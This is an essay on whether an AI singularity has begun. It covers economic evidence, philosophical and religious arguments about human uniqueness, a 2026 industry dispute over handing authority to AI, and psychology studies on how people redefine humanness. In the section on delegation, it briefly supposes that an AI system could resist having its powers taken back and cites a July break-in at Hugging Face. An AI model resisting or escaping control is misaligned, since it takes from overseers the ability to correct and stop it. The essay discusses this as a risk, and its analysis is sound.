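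Even then, a bottleneck like Anthropic's code reviews can stop faster tasks from producing more output. Soto and colleagues also point out that statisticians often infer a service's output from what customers pay, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output, and that they don't count some of what companies spend on reorganising their work around AI.

Altman expects this problem to grow. He said on the December podcast that AI would make things so cheap that "GDP may go down" while people's lives improved greatly. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the economist Michael Spence also thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. They could be right, since a cheap pill that cured the common cold, one of Altman's examples, would reduce sales of cold remedies. But it would also reduce sick days, which can be counted.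 Anyone who dismisses GDP as a measure should say which other figures ought to change, because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

Economic statistics can also be misread as signs of a singularity. Building data centres adds to output even if the AI inside them turns out not to be useful. Soto and colleagues found that software, computers and related construction contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026. A strong quarter may therefore reflect spending on AI rather than gains from using it. A better sign would be productivity pulling ahead in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information. Productivity does grow faster in those industries, but Soto and colleagues found that the trends had been fairly consistent over time.

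### When forecasts stop working

Vinge's singularity is a limit to human foresight, which neither GDP nor a test of AI's research ability measures directly. Altman's recent remarks fit this meaning. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026) reports him as saying that scientific discovery has sped up so much that history is no longer a reliable guide, and that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

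Bad forecasts alone do not show that the future has become unpredictable. Most forecasters misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, but *AI 2027* came close on the general pace. If the singularity had begun, even the best forecasters would fail, because machines rather than people would be driving events. Altman wants to cap how far AI can get ahead of people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He is proposing to prevent the singularity that Vinge described, which makes sense only if it has not happened yet.

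Whether a singularity has begun therefore depends on the meaning, and each meaning needs its own evidence:

| Meaning | Evidence that it has begun | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI research keeps accelerating with the same number of people and chips | Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, but no leading company has published a test of whether the loop sustains itself |
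| Limit to human foresight | The best forecasters fail even a year or two ahead because machines drive events | Most forecasters badly misjudged mathematics, but some predicted the pace of AI well, and people still set AI's goals |
| Very fast technological change | Growth, productivity and daily life change several times faster than before, for years | AI gets about 13 times cheaper each year, but US productivity is growing at close to its average since 1947 |

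## Arguments about what would remain unique to humans

Whether or not a singularity has begun, machines already do things that philosophers once thought only people could do. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine that looked exactly like a human being and described two ways to tell the difference:

1. The machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it, but it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.
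2. It might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others. Each part of a machine suits a particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation. Descartes thought no real machine could have enough parts to act sensibly in all the circumstances of life.

Descartes concluded that people have a soul that matter alone could not produce. But his evidence was what people can do, so his argument makes human uniqueness depend on abilities a machine might gain. Language models now give sensible answers to almost anything people type, which Descartes thought no machine could do. His point that machines lack human versatility still fits them fairly well, since even GPT-6 Astra is far better at research mathematics than at office work.

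That gap may not last either. Turing thought that people who complained about machines' narrow range of behaviour were really complaining about their small memories, which until shortly before he wrote had rarely held even a thousand digits. He also argued that people keep naming things machines will never do because they have seen thousands of clumsy, single-purpose machines and assume that all machines must be like that. When machines gain an ability once thought unique to humans, someone can always name another that machines still lack, but human uniqueness then consists only of what engineers have not yet made machines do.

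### Freud's three blows and a fourth

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, thought that science had been taking away humanity's special status for centuries. *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920) describes three blows to human self-love:

- Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. People had taken its central position as a sign that they ruled the world.
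- Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. People had denied that animals could reason and had claimed an immortal soul for themselves.
- Psychoanalysis showed that much of mental life is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house". Freud considered this the most painful blow.

Later writers added machines to the list. In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that people would soon stop seeing a sharp break between themselves and the machines they make. According to Publishers Weekly, he held that the two differ only in degree and that a new kind of human, "Homo comboticus", would replace "precomputer Man". Kirkus Reviews found the book provocative but "finally, unconvincing". The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a related argument in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), comparing Turing to Copernicus. He argued that computers ended the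 human monopoly on processing information, though he doubts that they understand anything.

The comparison between machine intelligence and the Copernican revolution is weaker than it looks, because Copernicus corrected a false belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. People really were the best mathematicians on Earth in 1950, and a machine that overtakes them ends that superiority. The fact that science has corrected false beliefs is therefore poor evidence about whether a true one will stop being true. Medieval cosmology also made the centre the lowest point in the universe, and Dante put hell there, so it was not clearly a place of honour.

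The practical effects differ too, because people can lose jobs and the right to make decisions when a machine does their work better, whereas nobody lost either when the Earth was found to move. In his account of the second blow, Freud wrote that humans first came to dominate the animals and then, not content with that, imagined a gulf between themselves and other species. Darwin closed the gulf but didn't end the dominance. AI could instead end human dominance in thinking while remaining very different from a person. Mazlish's argument is mainly about the gulf, so it could be right even if machines never surpassed anyone.

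Freud also had a motive for telling the story this way, since it let him blame resistance to psychoanalysis on wounded pride. People can dismiss doubts about AI as wounded pride too. But a mathematician who hates the idea of a machine proving theorems may still be right that a particular proof has a gap.

### Consciousness

Some people would base human worth on consciousness rather than abilities. A calculator is better than a child at arithmetic, but only the child can enjoy something or suffer. On this view, a machine could outdo people at every task and still matter no more than the calculator if it weren't conscious.

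Many specialists think machines could be conscious as well. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, mostly philosophers, forecasters and researchers on AI or digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those whose lives could go well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a typical human's. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. For creation by a given year, they were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind.

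These numbers are opinions about a question that nobody knows how to test. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. However, they also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the US public gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, so the date does not come only from enthusiasts.

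Consciousness would not make humans unique even if no machine ever had it, because dogs can suffer too. It may be why people matter, but other conscious creatures would then matter for the same reason. If machines became conscious, there could be many more interests to weigh against human ones. Respondents' median estimate was that, within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. A government dividing up electricity or money might then have to consider them without being sure which of them felt anything. Respondents expected many digital minds to say they were conscious, but also expected a minority of machines that were not conscious to say so.

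### Bodies, death and other people

Another argument is that people grow up in bodies, depend on one another and die, and no program lives this way. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, develops this view. It treats body and soul as a single nature, so thinking involves the whole person. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and they learn "with others" and "through others". An AI system can learn from descriptions of grief without having lost anyone. The note concludes that "no AI application can genuinely experience empathy".

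Death matters to this argument because it limits what a person can do and makes some choices more serious. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that the Greek gods could not be brave in the human sense, since they could not die. Similarly, a program with a backup copy might make the same choice as a firefighter who enters a burning house, but it would not be risking death.

Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that could enjoy strawberries and cream, but he granted that the lack of such bodily pleasures would make it harder for people and machines to be friends.

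However, dogs also have bodies, form attachments and die, so none of this separates humans from other animals. A robot could, in principle, learn through its body for years and have no backup copy. The Vatican could reply that such a machine would still only simulate relationships, but this assumes that the machine would have no inner life, which raises the problem of consciousness again.

The argument is more convincing about particular people than about humanity in general. Parents would not exchange their daughter for a cleverer child, because they do not love her for being the best one available. A machine therefore could not take her place by outperforming her. Most people care more about this kind of attachment than about their rank as thinkers, but it does not make humans unique. People can be just as attached to a particular cat, and some are already attached to chatbots.

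### A dignity that does not depend on ability

The Vatican's note also argues that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on skill or achievement. No machine's success could refute this argument. On this view, an unconscious patient or an unborn child has the same worth as anyone else. The note warns that if people treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent, they may start to value each other for the work they can do.

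The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) has since taken up the subject of "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. An encyclical is a papal letter with more authority than a note from Vatican offices. Leo signed this one on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers' rights. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI in a tradition of Catholic teaching that judges an economy by how it treats people.

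It is hard to explain why all humans have this dignity and no machine could. A believer can appeal to God, but that will not persuade anyone who does not share the belief. A secular defender might say that simply being human is enough. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this preference speciesism and compares it to racism, because it favours a group without identifying any morally relevant trait in its members. Basing dignity on reason instead would make it depend on an ability again. *Antiqua et Nova* itself calls intelligence an essential part of how people resemble God, but it treats reason as part of human nature, "whether exercised well or poorly", so a person in a coma still has it. Someone could then ask why a machine that reasons well should count for less than a being whose nature is to reason but who cannot.

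People can act on the principle without agreeing on the answer. The note calls the human rights tradition a point of convergence, though supporters of human rights have always disagreed about where those rights come from. Agreement on the principle is enough to protect people from losing their standing when machines outperform them, but it does not settle whether a machine should have standing too.

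Religion does not settle what would remain unique to humans. To the objection that God has given souls to people but not to machines, Turing replied that this seemed to limit God's power. If God wished to give an elephant a soul, he could presumably also give it a suitable brain, and the same would be true of a machine. Its builders would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates", much as parents do. *God, souls, and Turing* defends the theological objection against the usual view that Turing easily disposed of it. Turing's reply leaves a gap, because a believer can accept that God could give a machine a soul and still see no reason to think that he would.

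### Whether being unique matters

Turing had little patience with the wish for humans to be special. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He thought it too insubstantial to need refuting. He wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate" and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

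This reasoning is hard to fault, since a dreadful outcome can still happen. Many people also live happily without being the best at anything, and piano teachers don't usually stop playing because concert pianists exist. If people can accept that millions of other people surpass them, perhaps they can accept machines that do. Psychological experiments could test how they actually react.

But dread can be a good reason not to build such a machine, even though it is not evidence that the machine is impossible. Being the most intelligent species has also given humans control over what happens to every other species, and people who do not care about being unique may still care about losing that control. Turing himself said in a 1951 talk that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

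### Who should have the final say

Some people argue that machines should take over the decisions they make better than humans do. Once driverless cars are clearly safer than human drivers, for example, every journey with a person at the wheel adds to the risk that someone will die. They apply the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention.

Giving a person the final say can make results worse. Suppose a diagnostic system gets 5 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong out of 100 and a doctor gets 10 wrong, never in the same case. They will disagree 15 times. If the doctor always overrules the system, patients get 10 wrong diagnoses instead of 5. Overruling it helps only if the doctor is right more than half the times she does it, so she needs some way to recognise the system's mistakes. Recognising them gets harder as systems improve. If the system made only 1 error, the doctor would be right in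 1 of 11 disagreements.

This calculation assumes everyone agrees on what a right answer is. A diagnosis is either correct or incorrect, but there is no error rate for dividing a budget between schools and pensions. A machine might predict the effects of each budget far better than any minister and still have no special claim to say which effects people should want. The philosopher David Estlund's reply to proposals for rule by experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", applies to machines as well. Democracies do not give more intelligent people extra votes, though John Stuart Mill proposed something similar in 1861, and Britain let many university graduates vote twice until Parliament abolished the practice in 1948. If superior intelligence does not entitle some people to govern others, it is not obvious why it should entitle a machine to do so.

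In its note, the Vatican also argues that only people are moral agents, so ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI must rest with them. This does not require a person to approve every decision. A doctor who signs off on a diagnosis she cannot assess is mostly taking the blame for a decision she did not make. The Vatican also holds users of AI responsible for the power they delegate to it, which applies to a hospital that chose the system and can stop using it.

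### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became public within the AI industry on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's head, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

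Mills also collected Amodei's earlier statements. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

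Leaders at other companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". His colleague Dean Ball called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good. Among politicians, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

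Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender free will to AI, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes handing government to AI, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, partly to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

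Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

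"Free will" is a misleading name for what they disagree about, since a passenger in a driverless taxi still has free will and can choose the destination. On government, the executives' public positions are close, as Wang and Amodei both reject a handover of society. Amodei's earlier remarks about cars and medicine are consistent with his denial. His remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented the idea as one possibility, not a plan. His denial also does not show what his employees think.

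The harder cases involve giving an AI system more than a single task but less than a whole government. An AI system that directs medical research decides which diseases get attention first, and one that commands weapons can start a war. People already delegate decisions of this size to each other. Many elected governments let a central bank set interest rates because its economists are likely to do it better, and this is safe because parliament can change the law. With a highly capable AI system, a government might keep the legal right to take a power back but lose the practical ability to do so. After twenty years, a country might have nobody left who could run its hospitals or power grid without the system. The system might also resist, and developers still have only a limited ability to prevent that, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

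## How people respond when machines match them

Psychologists have tested how people react when a machine does something only people could do before. Much of this work began with AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University noticed that people who discussed its victories often sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still could not do. They wondered whether these people were changing their idea of what it means to be human.

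### The AI effect

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. When 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute, they put humans ahead on all 20, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

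In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, and Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". Their five studies had 5,111 participants in all, and in one experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

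Santoro and Monin had also expected people to lower their ratings of the abilities humans share with AI, but they did not. People who read about AI gave more weight to love and morality, and still considered logic just as much a part of being human.

Korean researchers had reported a similar pattern earlier. In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) first found that AlphaGo's win threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. They then prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. These participants were more inclined than a control group to call qualities such as emotional responsiveness uniquely human, and to rate humans above machines on them.

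Both teams started from social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. When their group compares badly on one quality, members can protect their self-image by giving more weight to another, a strategy psychologists call "social creativity".

### Whether people devalue what machines can do

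The 2025 paper *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, from China, found that people downgrade abilities they share with machines. It reports three experiments with 920 people. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the capacity to think and act. Another read that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

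The average rating was 4.65 in the ChatGPT group, 5.01 in the group that read nothing and 5.20 in the Roomba group. The gap between the first two is a moderate 0.46 standard deviations. About 63% of the time, a randomly chosen person from the ChatGPT group would give a lower rating than one from the group that read nothing. The second and third experiments also asked about the capacity to feel, and those ratings did not change.

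This result is hard to interpret because the scale compares humans with robots. Someone might at first think that planning is essential for humans but not for robots, and answer 7. If the article convinces them that robots need planning too, they should answer 4, even if they think planning is as important to being human as before. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and found no drop.

The difference in the questions is a better explanation than the one in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. That paper suggests that earlier studies used abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people had long regarded as shared with machines and may already have rated low. But Santoro and Monin's list also included logic, language and communication, and communication was one of the seven abilities in the Chinese study.

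The third experiment tested whether a sense of threat causes the change. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots now had agency like that of humans, and the other half read that the resemblance was superficial. The first group felt that the line between humans and machines was much more blurred than the second group did, but rated agency only about 0.23 standard deviations lower. This effect is small and depends on the same scale.

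### Creativity, and AI that seems to have feelings

People threatened by automation tend to emphasize their creativity rather than simply retreat to whatever machines are worst at. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) reports nine studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki with more than 2,300 participants. Participants who read that automation threatened their job prospects were more likely to mention creative skills in a job application than those who read that the competition came from foreign workers. Graphic designers and students of science and engineering also became more interested in creative training.

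This happened even when the researchers described AI as excellent at creative tasks. Social skills such as teamwork got no similar boost, although people considered them hard to automate. Participants seem to have chosen the skills they expected to become more valuable alongside AI. But most of these choices were about hypothetical jobs, and applicants want to impress an employer, so the skills they put in a cover letter may differ from those they think make them human.

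AI that seems to have feelings can have the opposite effect from the one Santoro and Monin found. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI shows social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a more humanlike mind, and then judge other people, such as employees, to be less human and treat them worse. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers' explanation is that people start to group humans with AI but still think AI has less of a mind, so their opinion of humans falls towards their opinion of AI. The effect weakened when the AI also had abilities that no human could have. A machine may therefore lead people to emphasise what is special about humans if it is clearly different from them, but make humans look less special if it seems similar.

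### What a short article can show

Because Santoro and Monin assigned the articles at random, they can conclude that reading about AI caused the difference in ratings. One of their studies also tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But people rated the attributes soon after reading, so the experiments don't show whether the change lasted a week or affected anyone's life.

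In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Santoro and Monin also note that participants in their experiments read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use these models every day still feel threatened. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect or make people used to AI, and a single article cannot show which.

Ratings also don't measure whether people will pay more for something made by a human. *Creative destruction* (2026) tested this in an experimental market for games. Games made entirely by AI did better than those made by amateurs or professionals, even when buyers knew who had made them. Buyers would not pay more for a game when it was labelled "human-made" or when they were told that the money would go to the person who made it. The human makers had expected to outsell the AI until they saw its work.

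Buyers may still value human involvement in other things. Someone happy to play a machine-made game might not want a machine to write their father's eulogy. But the result shows that people can think human qualities are important without paying extra for products that involve them. The game makers also enjoyed their work and took pride in it, and *Creative destruction* points out that ordinary economic measures would not record this loss if AI replaced them.

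### What the public expects

In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,005 US adults about how AI would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. About equal changes for better and worse were expected by 41%, while 25% expected changes mostly for the worse and 9% mostly for the better. Another 5% expected little or no change, and 20% did not know.

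The Imagining the Digital Future Center defined the essence of being human broadly, as how people act, what they value, how they live and how they see themselves and the world. Someone who expects AI to make people lazier could therefore answer "worse" to its question without thinking humans will be any less special.

In Elon University's *Poll*, 55% of respondents expected AI to affect social and emotional intelligence more negatively than positively, and only 9% expected the reverse. The figures were 49% and 8% for empathy and moral judgment, and 42% and 9% for identity, meaning and purpose. Several of these traits resemble the distinctive attributes that people rated as more essential after reading about AI. People may therefore come to value these traits more while expecting AI to weaken them.

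People with more education were more worried, although they are usually more positive about new technology. This fits Turing's suspicion that intellectuals care most about human superiority, but more educated people may also know more about the risks. A later survey, Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), also found that most Americans think AI harms creative thinking and relationships. They were less negative about its effect on solving problems and making decisions.

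### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have lived with superhuman machines for a decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, four games to one. *Us vs. Them* (2017) drew on interviews with 22 people about the match and found that they tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", which fits the idea that people treat AI as a rival group.

Lee retired in 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had valued Go partly for the chance to be the best at it, and AlphaGo had taken that away.

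Strong Go programs became available to the public soon after the match, and the professionals who kept playing began to study with them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that were new to professional games, and these moves were more closely linked to good play than new moves had been before. Players may have copied some of them from a program, but the programs still led players to replace traditional habits with better ones.

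Professional Go has survived because its tournaments are contests between people. Using a program during a game is now cheating, and in 2020 the Korean Go association suspended a young professional for a year for doing so online. Other professions may not survive in the same way. Go spectators want to see which person wins, but a company that needs an accurate translation has no such reason to hire a human translator.

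Lee Sedol now teaches at UNIST, a Korean science university. Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho* reports a discussion between him and another Go champion about people's role in the age of AI. The message was that AI can answer faster, but people have to decide what to ask and how to make the answers their own. Choosing the questions may not remain up to people, since Claude has already chosen a new question for itself at least once, while working on the Riemann hypothesis. The need for people to make the answers their own is more likely to last, because nobody can understand an answer for someone else.

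### Mathematicians and understanding

The mathematicians' response also centred on understanding. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

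Fermat's Last Theorem shows what they mean. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Hardly anything depends on whether this is true, but Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s mattered because it connected two distant areas of mathematics, and other mathematicians have built on that connection since. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no explanatory paper, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have learned much less about why.

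One could accuse the medallists of moving the goalposts, because mathematicians have long given fame to whoever solves a hard problem first, and the Millennium Prizes are for solutions. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which people defend human achievement with an "ever-shrinking list of qualities" that AI still lacks. It also says that people judge AI more harshly than they judge each other for the same faults, such as being unreliable or succeeding by luck.

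But mathematicians described understanding as their goal long before AI threatened them. In 1994 William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He was thinking partly of the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Two mathematicians had proved this four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought people were uneasy about the proof less because they doubted it was correct than because they wanted to understand it.

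Mathematicians rarely had to choose between solutions and understanding, because a person who proved a theorem almost always understood the proof. A prize for the solution therefore also rewarded understanding. AI can now produce a solution that nobody understands, so mathematicians have to say which of the two they want.

The authorship dispute is more directly about credit. Quanta Magazine reported in November that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

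Reserving credit for people could be a way to protect their status, but there are other reasons for it. An author has to answer for mistakes, and credit matters to people because their careers depend on it, which as far as anyone knows isn't true of Claude. But naming only people can mislead readers about who did the work. If a model finds a proof after a single prompt, a reader who sees only the name of the person who typed the prompt will overestimate that person's contribution. A paper could avoid this by naming the people responsible for it and separately describing what the model did.

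### Remarks from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 account of how AI speeds up its work includes remarks from employees' internal discussions. One employee wrote that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". On days when everything breaks, the same person has "no idea what I've been up to anymore". This employee no longer feels needed, which is similar to what Lee described, and no longer understands the work, which is what the mathematicians fear.

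Another employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help with a script. This loss has little to do with ability. Each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". People who asked for help with a script would probably have said they wanted a working script. It became clear that they had also wanted the contact only once Claude could provide the script.

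A third employee was more confident and wrote that people are still better at seeing the bigger picture, but added "as of right now". These remarks show that people who understand AI well and have chosen to build it can still find it painful to work beside. The company selected the remarks and published them with permission, so they do not show how common such feelings are.

### Defending pride or learning what matters

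These reactions have at least two possible explanations. People may change their standard of humanness to protect their self-esteem, as social identity theory predicts. Or they may be learning what they valued all along. Until recently, everyone who could hold a conversation also had feelings, relationships and a life of their own, so nobody needed to ask which of these made other people important to them. People have to ask now that machines can talk but may feel nothing.

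The AI effect may also have a simpler cause. After reading about AI, people may take "essential to being human" to mean "what distinguishes humans from AI", just as someone describing a friend in a room full of tall people will mention her red hair rather than her height. They would then give different answers without feeling threatened or learning anything about their values. Researchers could check this by asking what people would least like to lose, or what they want for their children, without mentioning humans as a group.

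Other experiments could help to separate pride from learning:

| What researchers could do | If people are protecting their pride | If people are learning what they value |
|---|---|---|
| Praise humans for something unrelated before people read about AI | The change in ratings shrinks | The change stays about the same |
| Convince people that AI has gained a quality they call essential | They call it less essential | They still value it in people |
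| Compare people whose own skills AI threatens with everyone else | Those under threat change their ratings most | The change depends more on experience with AI than on threat |
| Ask again a year later, with a choice that costs money or time | The change fades or disappears when it costs something | The change lasts and affects what people do |

*Combating Identity Threat of Machine* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2019) comes close to testing the effect of praise. In the study, 210 Korean students read an article that made machine reasoning seem either more or less threatening. Some then read that experts rated humans highly for open-mindedness, while others read that experts rated humans rather poorly. The students then tried 30 logic problems, believing they were competing with an AI. Among those who had read the poor ratings, students who felt more threatened got fewer answers right, by about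 half a problem for each point on a six-point scale. There was no such difference among those who had read the high ratings.

This is only weak evidence of wounded pride. Which article the students read made almost no difference to their scores. Students who felt more threatened scored lower, but the researchers could not assign that feeling at random, and anxious students may both feel more threatened and do worse at logic. The study also measured performance, not what students thought essential to being human. Researchers could test that by combining the study's praise with Santoro and Monin's ratings.

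Two results count against the idea that people abandon every quality a machine acquires. Job applicants still emphasised creativity after reading that AI was good at it, and Santoro and Monin's participants did not downgrade logic. But the applicants may not have believed what they read, and people had known for decades that computers were good at logic. A better test would use a quality that people still think machines lack, such as a sense of humour, and have participants spend weeks with a machine that makes them laugh.

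Mathematics may soon provide a test outside the laboratory. In their declaration, the medallists set a standard of understanding that AI does not yet clearly meet. Suppose a model turns a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into a book that teaches mathematicians why the hypothesis is true and gives them ideas they can use elsewhere. If they welcome the book as the understanding they asked for, the declaration described what they really valued. But if they decide that understanding counts only when a person reaches it first, they were probably defending their status.
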